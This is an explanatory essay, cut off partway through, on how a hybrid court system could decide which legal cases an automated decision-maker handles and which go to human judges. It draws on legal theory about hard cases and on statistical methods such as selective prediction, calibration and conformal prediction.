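# Detecting which legal cases should go from an automated decision-maker to a human judge

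## What does it mean to send some cases to a machine and others to a human judge?

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide legal disputes, or to draft decisions that a person then approves. Many proposals would have software settle routine disputes and leave hard, new or especially important ones to human judges. Any such split needs a router, a component that decides whether each incoming case goes to the software or a judge. Sending a case from the software to a human judge is called escalation.

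Escalation to a human judge matters most in the rare disputes where a court should change the legal rule instead of applying it. This is called doctrinal change, and it includes overruling, narrowing or extending an earlier decision. Disputes that call for it can look ordinary. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held racially segregated public schools unconstitutional, yet the facts of segregation were familiar to American courts and earlier decisions had permitted it. A router that escalated only unusual-looking cases might well have left *Brown* with the machine.

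### How precedent works

In common-law countries such as England, India and the United States, a court's decision ends a dispute and also sets a precedent, which gives later courts a reason to decide similar disputes the same way. A later court normally has to follow the precedent if the earlier court sits higher in the same hierarchy.

Suppose a court has ruled that a landlord who never promised to make repairs owes nothing to a tenant hurt by a broken stair. When another tenant is hurt the same way, again with no promise in the lease, the court follows the precedent and the tenant loses. The next tenant fell in a shared hallway that only the landlord could repair. Here the court may distinguish the precedent, holding that it concerned stairs inside a tenant's own home. The rule survives but applies to fewer cases. Finally, a tenant sues on facts that match the losing cases in every respect,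 but the highest court overrules the precedent because it concludes that the rule was a mistake, or that housing has changed too much for it to make sense. Normally only the court that made a rule, or a court above it, can overrule it.

Distinguishing usually leaves a trace in the facts, since the court has to point to some difference (the hallway). Overruling need not leave any.

Much legal change is more gradual than this. The law professor Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, points out that a series of small reinterpretations can shift the law even when no single case is important enough for a textbook. Another law professor, Volokh (2019), notes in *Chief Justice Robots* that even courts applying a settled standard, such as "probable cause" for a search, develop it a little by setting benchmarks. The line between applying law and making it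 is therefore blurry, and a router that looked only for momentous cases would miss gradual change.

### How a classifier reaches an answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. To build one for the landlord cases, engineers collect past case files and label each with its outcome. The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers and adjusts them over many passes through these training data, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new file, it produces a score, such as 0.97 for "tenant loses". If the score is at or above a threshold, here 0.5, the landlord wins.

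The simplest router adds a second threshold, this one for the program's confidence. If *s* is the score for "tenant loses", the confidence in the higher-scoring answer is the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*. The system decides the case if that confidence reaches the threshold, perhaps 0.9, and otherwise sends it to a judge. Raising the threshold sends more cases to judges.

Suppose the training data include 1,000 broken-stair cases with no promise to repair, and tenants lost 970 of them. If nothing in the files separates the winners from the losers, the model will score a new case of this kind at about 0.97 for the tenant losing. A tenant whose case ought to end the rule gets the same score, so the case stays with the machine. The score is still a good forecast of what a court applying present law would do.

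Large language models can write a reasoned opinion instead of just giving a score. But each case must still go to either the machine or a judge, so a router built on a language model also needs a measure and a cut-off.

### Wu's hybrid courts

The best-known argument for dividing cases between machines and human judges comes from the Columbia law professor Tim Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*. Wu drew his evidence from Facebook and Twitter, which had automated much of their removal of forbidden speech but still faced hard questions, so they added human adjudicators. Facebook was then planning a review board for the most difficult cases. Wu expected courts to end up with a similar mixture and thought this would be good if done well. His model was the autopilot, which flies most of the journey while a pilot handles emergencies. He rejected the self-driving car as a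 model because its designers want to remove the human altogether.

In practice, he would automate filings, routine motions and perhaps frivolous cases, and judges would spend the time they saved on hard cases. He thought the existing use of software in bail and sentencing was "exactly backward", given how those decisions affect people's lives.

Wu gave two reasons for keeping human judges. The first is procedural fairness. Research by Tom Tyler and others suggests that litigants accept even rulings against them more readily when they feel heard. The second reason, that people handle hard cases better, has held up less well. Wu wrote that existing software could do little more than follow rules and replicate patterns. Language models now produce legal argument that reads like a judge's, so an argument for human judges in 2026 can't rest on a machine's inability to write an opinion.

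Wu's essay calls cases "hard" for several reasons. Software may miss context, such as by reading "I'm going to kill my husband" as a threat when it is a figure of speech. A case may be hard in the jurisprudential sense, because values conflict or the rule produces an absurd result. Legal theorists disagree about what makes a case hard in this sense, and about whether anyone can tell beforehand. Or the stakes may be so high that people want a human to decide regardless, as with a death sentence. High-stakes cases are easy to route because a fixed rule can send every capital case to a judge, with no detection needed.

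Someone or something must sort the rest, and Wu seems undecided about who. Early in the essay, he assigns human judges to decide hard cases "or to determine which are the hard cases". Near the end, he asks who should decide when a human decides, and suggests as a model certiorari, the procedure by which the US Supreme Court chooses which appeals to hear. He leaves whether people, machines or a mixture should run it as a design problem, though he calls the border between human and machine decisions the linchpin of the whole arrangement. Judges would have to look at every file to sort the cases, which would use up some of the time the system was meant to save, while a machine would have to recognise the cases it should not be deciding.

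### The fear of frozen law

Crootof wrote her article in response to Wu. She worries that putting rules and procedures into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence and so makes the law harder to change. She calls this technological-legal lock-in.

Training data are one source of the problem, because a system that learns from past decisions reproduces what courts used to do until someone retrains it. Crootof gives the example of an Amazon recruiting program that learned to penalise women because its data reflected who had traditionally succeeded at the company. Retraining helps only if somebody requires it and pays for it. Courts have the further difficulty that once machines settle most cases, most of the new decisions available for retraining are the machines' own.

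Turning a law into code also requires interpreting it. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. For the same driving scenario, programmers told to implement the letter of the law wrote software that issued about 498 tickets on average, with enormous variation within the group, while software from those told to implement its intent averaged 1.5. Somebody has to choose among such readings, and few people will see the choice once it is in the program. Bureaucratic inertia and lobbying then make it hard to change, much as they do with statutes.

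Crootof argues that human judges in a hybrid system may not catch decisions that have become unfair. Such systems aim to limit human discretion to outliers, but when society's values shift, the decisions that now seem unfair are common ones. If a thousand tenants lose under a bad rule, none of their cases looks like an outlier. She adds that judges may come to trust the software too much or lose the habit of questioning it.

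Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Human judges change without anyone planning it, as they have new experiences, retire and are replaced by younger people, whereas software does not change this way by itself. They also expect automation to alter what people want from courts. Because it is cheap and appears impartial, it would encourage a shift toward "codified justice", which favours standardisation, and away from "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretion and moral judgment. If they are right, the officials who set a router's thresholds could gradually come to see escalation as an inefficiency. Dividing the work between people and machines does not avoid this problem, and Re and Solow-Niederman warn that it could combine the faults of both.

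All of this is a forecast, and Crootof points to no court where lock-in has happened. Her example of a systemic injustice is the large gap between US sentences for crack and powder cocaine, which came from a statute that human judges applied. People can evidently lock in a bad rule without software. She claims only that software would strengthen a conservative tendency the common law already has, which seems plausible.

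### Volokh's case for AI judges

Volokh is much less worried. He argues that we should evaluate an AI judge only by its output. In his test, a program and, say, ten humans of average skill write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts grades how persuasive the opinions are without knowing who wrote them. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average human's, he sees little reason not to use it as a judge. He applies the same argument to appellate judges who develop the law.

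He also proposes avoiding lock-in by replacing the AI judge every three years and rerunning the contest. Panel members would serve staggered terms of perhaps eighteen years to limit sudden swings. He notes that human judges often hold values they formed decades earlier, so an AI judge chosen by a more current panel might keep up with public attitudes better than they do.

This would deal with a frozen model, but the law would then change through the selection of the next model rather than through individual cases. In the broken-stair example, a tenant with a good argument for overruling would depend on the panel having happened to favour a program open to that argument, and panels can only test for the controversies they think of.

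Volokh allows that people may want to keep the most contested constitutional questions for themselves. He imagines an all-human council that could review the AI supreme court's decisions. The council could choose its own cases, or Congress could assign it cases by subject, such as abortion or gun rights. Routing by subject works for disputes already known to be contentious, but it doesn't help with a rule whose injustice few people have noticed yet.

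Paar (2026) rejects Volokh's starting point, arguing that judging goes far beyond producing legal texts and that AI systems lack the evaluative skill and grasp of social context it requires. This disagreement affects what a router is for. On Volokh's view, a good enough machine could overrule precedents itself, and sending those cases to a human judge would be a concession to public feeling. Paar's argument implies that a machine should not overrule a precedent even if it could do so persuasively.

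### What machines do in late 2026

Official policy in the courts is closer to Paar. On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Pilots in England and Wales have covered tasks such as summarising, transcribing, redacting and building chronologies.

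India has more reason than most countries to automate, with a backlog of more than 56 million cases. But draft regulations that its Supreme Court released for consultation in June 2026 would bar machines from deciding cases, sentencing, or scoring anyone's risk for bail. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, quotes their central principle, that AI "shall function solely in an assistive capacity". Courts could still use it for scheduling, translation and legal research. In the United States, courts have mostly left the matter to individual judges, many of whom do not understand the technology well, according to *AI Jurisprudence*, an article on automated adjudication.

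Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes that parties agree to keep out of court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The software drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it. Cases are assigned to the software by category, based on the type of dispute and the parties' consent.

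If a person must approve every decision, there is formally no router, because every case reaches a human. In practice, a judge with hundreds of machine drafts to approve will read some more closely than others. Much of the routing problem therefore remains, because something, even if only the judge's fatigue, determines which drafts get a close reading.

### Three reasons to escalate

A case may need a human judge because the machine is likely to be wrong under current law, because the input is unfamiliar to it, or because the law itself should change. Detecting each of these requires a different signal.

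Suppose the broken-stair lease contains a handwritten line, "landlord to keep place sound". Whether that amounts to a promise to repair is a question under existing law, and a classifier may well get it wrong. An estimate of the chance of error is useful for deciding whether to send the case to a judge. Engineers can check such estimates by running the classifier on old cases and comparing its confidence with how often it was right.

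Suppose instead that the "stair" is the gangway of a houseboat, rented by the night through an app, and the training data contain nothing like it. The classifier will still return a score, possibly a high one, because it scores every file it receives. A measure of how far the file lies from the training files helps here, and it can be calculated without deciding who should win. It can also mislead, since an unusual file may raise a routine legal question.

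A tenant's case may involve an ordinary lease, an ordinary stair and a rule that is no longer justified. The classifier is confident and right about present law, and the file resembles hundreds of others. The evidence for dropping the rule lies mostly outside the facts of the case, in changes to the housing market, criticism from judges and scholars, decisions elsewhere that fit badly with the rule, or a lawyer's request to overrule it. There are also no labels for training a classifier to detect such cases, because the historical labels record the old rule being applied. The US appeals judge William Fletcher was talking about this sort of case at a 2024 conference when he said, "I don't trust the AI system to break the law when it should" (Atkins, 2024, *9th Circ. Judge Doubts AI 'Robot Judges' Can Replace Jurists*).

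The signals can also conflict. Better training on past decisions makes the classifier more accurate about present law, which helps in routine cases. But it also raises the classifier's confidence that this tenant loses, so a router that relies on confidence becomes even less likely to send the case to a judge.

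## Can easy cases be told from hard ones before they are decided?

A router has to sort a case before anyone has decided it, so it needs a sign of difficulty that is detectable in advance. Legal philosophers have long argued about what makes a case easy or hard. They were thinking of human judges, but each of the main theories implies a different sign for a router to use.

### Hart and the edges of words

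In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart called the clear applications the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later called this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". A judge can apply the law as it stands to cases in the core, but logic can't settle those in the penumbra, because the dispute is over how to classify the facts. The judge has to choose a classification in the light of some social aim.

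On this theory, a router needs to measure how far a case lies from the standard instances of a rule. That looks feasible, since software can compare a new case with old ones that everyone agreed on. But as Hart wrote, "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled", so someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

Hart also described a judge who pictures an ordinary car and mistakenly treats some of its features (it normally runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) as the definition of a vehicle. The judge bans an electric toy car and lets in bicycles, without noticing that there was any choice to make. A classifier trained on cars and lorries could make the same mistake. It might well be confident about the toy car, which has every feature it learned to associate with vehicles.

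Even a perfect detector of the penumbra would miss many of the cases where legal doctrine should change. The broken-stair tenant's case, for example, is in the core of the landlord's rule. Hart insisted on separating what the law is from what it ought to be, so for him the case is legally clear even if the rule is terrible.

### Fuller and the purpose of a rule

The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that words alone don't make even the core cases easy. His example is a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

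Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. falls asleep sitting upright. A second man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept in the station. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law.

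He also explained why some cases feel easy. Whether the park rule exists to keep the place quiet or to protect people walking there, a noisy car has to stay out, so nobody needs to ask which purpose is right. This suggests a test for a router. The router would list the plausible purposes of a rule, work out the result under each, and escalate the case if the results differ from one another or from the plain wording. The truck on its pedestal makes no noise and endangers nobody, so the test would send that case to a judge.

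A language model could probably draw up such a list of purposes, but the list would have to include the one that turns out to matter, and lawyers often disagree about which one that is. On Fuller's view, the wording alone never shows that a case is safe to automate, so the router would also have to consider purposes in every case, which is a good part of a judge's work.

Researchers have since run the park rule as an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes a study in which Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida asked laypeople whether various acts broke a rule. The acts were of four types:

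- Both the text and the purpose forbid the act (driving into the park at full speed).
- Only the text forbids it (the truck on a pedestal).
- Only the purpose forbids it (walking around swinging a chainsaw).
- Neither forbids it (a calm walk).

Participants saw a violation most often in the first type, then in the second, then in the third, and few saw one in the last. Later studies found that text affects these judgments more than purpose does overall, especially among lawyers.

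People disagree about Fuller's truck even though the wording is clear, so a router that checked only the wording would miss the disagreement. The results also suggest that it matters who labels the training data. Lawyers tend to follow the text more than laypeople do, so they would probably mark fewer cases of this kind as hard.

### Schauer's defence of easy cases

Fuller claimed that wording never settles a case without an inquiry into purpose. If he were right, it would be hard to identify any group of cases that a machine could safely decide from the wording alone. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2008) argues in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was wrong about language but noticed a real problem.

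People can understand sentences they have never heard before, which would be impossible if words took all their meaning from the occasion of their use. Schauer, an American lawyer, says he would understand more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than of a French code provision on free expression, which he knows rather well, because the statute is in English. Fuller's example of veterans who want to mount a truck in a park as a memorial, despite a rule against vehicles, also relies on words having some meaning apart from context. The truck is a good counterexample only because it is a vehicle, and nobody would have thought the rule stopped the veterans from planting a bed of poppies.

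Schauer therefore separates what a rule means from whether a judge may depart from it when the result is bad. Legal systems differ in how much departure they allow. The truck is an easy case in a court that holds strictly to wording, where the memorial loses, but a hard case in a court where purpose can override wording. A router couldn't classify it from the case file alone. Officials would also have to specify how closely their courts follow the text, which is itself contested.

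Clarity also depends on the audience. "Replevin" and "bailment" are clear to lawyers but not to most other people, while "speech" and "complaint" have both a legal and an everyday meaning. A router that relied on everyday usage could classify a settled legal term as unclear, or apply a word's everyday meaning where the legal one was intended.

Schauer seems right that some cases are easy, at least in the sense that the wording has a clear answer. That makes automation possible, but it doesn't show that a court should give that answer.

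### Dworkin and the pull of principle

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit under the will of the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity, but not for murder. The majority refused to let Palmer inherit, even though, as Schauer points out, it agreed with the dissent that the statute, read literally, gave him the property.

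Ronald Dworkin made *Riggs v. Palmer* famous in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he used it against Hart. He argued that the law consists of principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or it doesn't, but a principle, such as the one that nobody should profit from their own wrong, is something judges must weigh against other considerations. Dworkin held that a judge in a hard case is still looking for an answer in the law, and that the right answer is the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole.

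A router built on this theory would have to detect when a principle is strong enough to displace a rule that clearly applies. A murder in an inheritance case is a fairly good sign of this. But there is no complete list of principles, and a principle from one area of law can bear on a case in another, so the router would have to check a case against a large part of the legal system to be sure it was easy.

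Dworkin's theory fits the case of the tenant with the broken stair better than Hart's does. Suppose courts have started to hold shopkeepers and employers liable for dangerous stairs. A judge following Dworkin could then argue that the landlord's immunity no longer fits the rest of the law. The evidence for this would be in the shop and factory cases, so a router that looked only at housing disputes would miss it.

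The two theories also give different reasons for wanting a human judge. Hart wrote that somebody has to "take the responsibility" for a choice in the penumbra, and a person might be needed for that however well a machine argues. If hard cases have right answers, as Dworkin believed, a good enough machine could in principle find them.

### Gardner's program

In the 1980s, Anne von der Lieth Gardner tried to make a computer tell easy legal questions from hard ones. *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) presented her design, and a book followed in 1987. At about the same time, Richard Susskind defended purely rule-based legal software, arguing that rules have a core of certainty. He trusted lawyers to recognize problems that fell outside that core, whereas Gardner wanted the program to detect them.

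The program worked on law-school exam questions about offer and acceptance, the part of contract law that determines whether two people's dealings have produced a contract. In a review of Gardner's book *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, Evens (1989) describes this area as "rule-guided but not rule-governed", because it depends more on past cases than on statutes.

It handled problems such as whether the following exchange creates a contract. A buyer sends a telegram asking whether a seller will supply a carload of salt at a stated price. The seller wires back, "Accept your offer." The buyer then finds cheaper salt elsewhere and wants to back out.

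The program took the facts as logical formulas instead of English sentences. The notation was designed with special attention to reported speech, since contract disputes often depend on who said what to whom. The program used the formulas to determine which statements counted as declarations and which of those were legal acts.

It then tried to move through a network of legal situations, along links with labels such as "offer" and "acceptance". In the salt example, it could reach a contract through the seller's telegram only if the buyer's telegram was an offer. If-then rules defined the main categories. For example, an offer roughly had to show a willingness to be bound on reasonably definite terms.

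Sooner or later, the definitions run out. No further rule may explain what counts as showing a willingness to be bound. Gardner's approach was to look for trouble at points like this, and a question could be hard for any of three reasons:

- **Missing rules.** The analysis reaches a term that the legal rules don't define, and neither everyday knowledge nor the stored examples supply an answer.
- **Conflicting rules.** Two rules apply and lead to different results, as can happen where lawyers disagree about what the law is.
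- **Open-textured terms.** Everyday knowledge suggests an answer, but the program also checks it against stored examples, which were typical fact patterns rather than full precedents. If the matching examples all point the same way, the question is easy. If they point both ways, it is hard.

The buyer's telegram is hard for the last reason. It looks like an enquiry about price, which is not normally an offer, but it also names a quantity and a price, as an offer to buy would. The program followed both readings without choosing between them and set out the possible analyses as a tree. On one branch, the seller has accepted an offer and there is a contract. On the other, the seller's telegram is at most a new offer, which the buyer is free to ignore.

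Gardner's tests suit the purpose of escalation better than a confidence threshold does, because they check whether the other side has a respectable argument, even one that rarely wins, and show the judge which question is in doubt. A classifier's confidence reflects how similar cases came out.

There is little evidence that the program worked. Gardner considered its performance adequate on a narrow class of problems and thought the method could extend to other areas. The book traces the program's steps through several examples, which shows how it reasoned but does not measure how often it would overlook a hard question in cases Gardner had never seen. Real disputes also arrive as messy documents, and turning these into logical formulas was a large job in the 1980s. Language models can now do much of it, so tests like Gardner's may be more practical today than when she devised them.

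The tests still fail on the broken stair. There is a rule, no other rule conflicts with it, and the tenant loses in every stored example, so the program would classify the question as easy. It would classify it as hard only if someone had already entered a competing rule or an example in which the tenant won. The program could therefore detect recorded disagreements among lawyers, but had no way to identify other questions on which lawyers ought to disagree.

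### Lawmaking in ordinary cases

All of this assumes that judges make law in hard cases and only apply it in easy ones. The law professor Andrew Michaels gives reason to doubt that in *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers* (2020). He argues against replacing US federal judges with software, partly because judges shape the law as they balance respect for precedent against the need to adapt it to unforeseen circumstances. If they do some of this in cases that look easy, a hybrid system hands software some lawmaking along with the routine work.

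Crootof's point about small reinterpretations suggests that the law does change through cases that look easy. In a hypothetical example, landlords must make repairs within a "reasonable time", and courts have usually accepted six weeks for a broken boiler. One judge finds five weeks too long for a family with a baby. A year later, another finds four weeks too long in a cold January. Both judges think they are applying the existing standard. After a few hundred such rulings, lawyers are telling landlords to fix boilers within two weeks.

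Suppose a machine trained on the older decisions takes over these disputes. The standard stays near six weeks, however good the router is, because it would have changed only as slightly different judgments accumulated, and the machine doesn't make them.

Trial judges do much of this work. The federal trial judge Michael Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, counts "evolutionary development of the law" among the benefits of lawful judicial discretion that a system without human judges would lose. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that artificial systems produce or substantially shape can have the legitimacy of human law, even if the machines reason perfectly. If the machine's decisions did change the standard, that question would apply to cases about boilers as much as to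 cases about constitutional rights.

Michaels also worries that without human judges, fewer people would pay attention to the law. He is mainly concerned with the courts' power to check the other branches of government, but handing over only some cases could do similar damage on a smaller scale. A judge who hears landlord disputes every week is much better placed to notice that a rule has begun to produce bad results than one who sees only the escalated disputes.

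A natural reply is that most disputes can be resolved by applying settled rules. Hart thought that the legal realists, who stressed the uncertainty of law, had paid too much attention to the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule applies. Schauer notes that Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, had conceded the point when he compared the place of litigated cases among all disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. According to *How Many Cases Are Easy?* (Fischman, 2020), many judges estimate that about 10% of cases are hard.

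That figure may not hold for every court. Economic models of litigation predict that parties will settle the easy disputes, so the ones that remain should be mostly hard. Fischman's own estimates, which rely on how often judges disagree, vary widely by subject. Disagreement in labour and environmental appeals in Washington, D.C., was consistent with 90% of cases being easy. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, judges disagreed so often in asylum appeals that many cases must have been hard, or many decisions clearly wrong, or both. A court that automated 90% of its cases in every subject would therefore risk automating many hard asylum cases.

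The reply works best where a rule leaves nothing to adjust. If a tenant has thirty days to appeal and files on day forty, a judge who rejects the appeal barely develops the law. The reply is much weaker for standards such as "reasonable time" or "good faith", whose content comes largely from the decisions that apply them. A court could therefore automate questions about fixed rules more freely and keep judges involved in a good share of questions about standards, even when the software's confidence score is high. This would reduce the savings, since many routine disputes involve a standard.

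### Cases that change sides

*Four Futures of Legal Automation* (Pasquale and Cashwell, 2015) gives plausible examples of easy cases, such as a breach of contract where the contract itself clearly describes the damages, or a typical rear-end collision that damages only the bodywork. It adds that such disputes usually settle quickly out of court, so automating the judge's part may save less than it seems. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) accepts that apps can handle much of the work of sealing an old criminal record when the only question is whether and when an eligible record exists, but warns that software falters on more complex questions.

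However, Pasquale and Cashwell point out that deregulation can turn hard cases into easy ones by taking away people's rights, and that new rights can make easy cases hard. Suppose a legislature requires every rented home to be "fit to live in". The broken-stair case, which tenants used to lose automatically, now depends on whether a home with a broken stair is fit. If the legislature instead bars all injury claims against landlords, even the case of the tenant who fell in the shared hallway becomes easy, because the tenant automatically loses.

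A router would therefore need to re-sort its cases whenever the law changes. Pasquale and Cashwell expect automated legal software to miss at least some changes, because they come from courts and agencies as well as legislatures. Officials should also be careful when interpreting a rising share of easy cases, which could mean that the law has become clearer or that one side has lost the right to argue.

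## Can a prediction model tell when it is likely to get a case wrong?

Gardner's program looked for legal reasons to doubt an answer. It takes less work to estimate statistically how likely the answer is to be wrong. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it abstains, and the case goes to a judge. Researchers have tried this mainly on legal judgment prediction, the task of predicting the outcome of a court case from a written description of it.

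### Confidence, coverage and error

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines a selective predictor as a pair of functions, one that predicts the outcome and one that determines whether to release the prediction. The simple router for the broken-stair cases is a selective predictor. It uses the probability of the most likely outcome as its confidence score, which is a common choice.

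Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a court tests a model on 1,000 old landlord disputes and gets these results:

| Confidence threshold | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 28 | 70% | 4% |
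| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 30% | 1% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold. If the confidence score were unrelated to whether the model was right, the error rate would stay near 10% however few cases the model answered. If the score were perfect, the 100 mistakes would have the lowest confidence, and the model could answer the other 900 cases without error. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

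The court then has to pick a point on the curve. It can set a maximum error rate and automate as many cases as that allows, or it can send judges as many cases as they have time for and accept the resulting error rate. A court with a large backlog would probably do the latter, and its threshold would then depend more on staffing than on the harm a mistake does.

### Chow's rule

A third option is to assign a numerical penalty to mistakes. Chi-Keung Chow worked out the best policy for character recognition in 1957, and *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) applies the same reasoning to legal cases.

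Let *p* be the chance that the machine's answer is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of human review. Leaving the case with the machine costs *p* × *E* on average, and sending it to a judge costs *R*. Review therefore costs less when *p* is greater than *R*/*E*.

If an error is ten times as bad as the burden of a judge's review, the system should refer a case to a judge when the chance of error exceeds 10%. It should therefore decide a case with a confidence of 0.97, where the chance of error is 3%, and refer one with a confidence of 0.85, where the chance is 15%.

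The two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Wrongly turning away an injured tenant might count as 20 units of harm, and wrongly making a landlord pay might count as 5. To keep the expected harm at or below 1 unit, the machine could reject a tenant's claim only if the chance of error was at most 5%, but it could award damages if the chance was up to 20%.

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to decide how much weight to give an error, which is a political question as much as a technical one. The rule in this form also gives review a fixed weight, as if judges never made mistakes.

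### Calibration

Chow's rule needs confidence scores that are accurate as probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and overconfident if fewer are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

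ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 400 in a bin with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful for sorting cases. Saka's test data comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases in that data. A program that predicted a violation with 89.8% confidence in every case would have an ECE of zero, but it wouldn't help choose which cases a judge should see.

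A model's confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated and still rank cases well. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that rescaling the scores leaves selective accuracy unchanged as long as their order stays the same. A court that sends judges the 20% of cases in which the model is least confident therefore needs only a good ranking, but a court that applies Chow's rule also needs calibrated scores.

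The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out cases. With two outcomes, this keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can correct the threshold for sending cases to a judge but can't change which cases the model is least confident about.

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In one of Saka's examples, the national courts had rejected an elderly man's paternity claim as filed too late. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored each of the nine paragraphs of facts for how strongly it pointed to a violation, and the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.97. Saka then combined them with a standard formula for updating odds, starting from the 89.8% base rate, so any paragraph that scored below 0.898 counted as evidence *against* a violation. The formula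 gave a 12% chance of a violation, although the Court had found one. A plain average of the nine scores gives 79%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any existing model. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible outcomes and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

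Suppose a court has 99 decided cases that it didn't use for training, and it wants to give each new case a set of possible outcomes that includes the actual one 90% of the time. It scores each decided case by subtracting the probability the model gave the actual outcome from 1, so less likely outcomes get higher scores. It then finds the 90th smallest score, which might be 0.7. For a new case, it keeps every outcome that would score 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives a tenant a 97% chance of losing, only that outcome stays in the set and the machine decides the case. If the chances are 60–40, both outcomes stay and the case goes to a judge.

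The guarantee holds because, if the new case is the same sort of case as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the order. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

"The same sort of case" here means that the cases are exchangeable, so shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes this as the method's only assumption. It's weaker than most statistical assumptions, but it can easily fail in court, since new kinds of disputes arrive and the law changes.

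Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over the old cases and the new one together, as *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) makes clear, so it doesn't limit the chance of error for any particular tenant. It also doesn't apply separately to the cases the machine decides. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain both outcomes. Those 60 can't be wrong, so all 10 permitted misses may fall among the 40 cases the machine decides, which would make a quarter of its decisions wrong.

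Something like this happened in Saka's experiment. With a standard conformal method set to 95%, the machine decided 29% of the Court's cases and was right in only 85.9% of them, which is less often than if it had answered "violation" every time.

Saka then tuned the system, with a separate threshold for each outcome and a statistical limit on the error rate. Accuracy rose to 96.8%, but the system now decided only 14% of cases. Saka, who works at a legal AI company, stresses that the 86% sent to human review included 96.3% of the would-be errors. This is less impressive than it looks, because sending the same number of cases at random would have caught about 86% of the errors.

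The limit also failed for the rarer outcome, in which the applicant loses. When Saka repeated the test on 200 random splits of the data, errors for that outcome exceeded the limit in 46% of them. Random splitting also makes the test easier than real use, because it makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. A court would have to calibrate on past cases and decide new ones, which may differ.

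### Which models rank their mistakes well

*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (T.Y.S.S, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of building a selective predictor for the same court. The study used about 11,000 cases, including 9,000 from 2001–2016 for training and 1,000 from 2017–2019 for testing. In one task, the models predicted which of 14 Convention articles the applicant claimed a state had violated. In a second, they predicted which articles the Court found it had violated. In a third, they predicted the Court's findings given the applicant's allegations, which is closest to what a court does.

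For each task, the team tried 80 combinations of five pre-trained language models, four training methods and four confidence scores. One score was the probability the model gave its top answer. The other three used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same case through the network several times (ten here), with different random parts switched off each time. If the answers vary a lot between runs, confidence is low. The three scores combine the runs differently, and one, BALD, measures how much the runs disagree.

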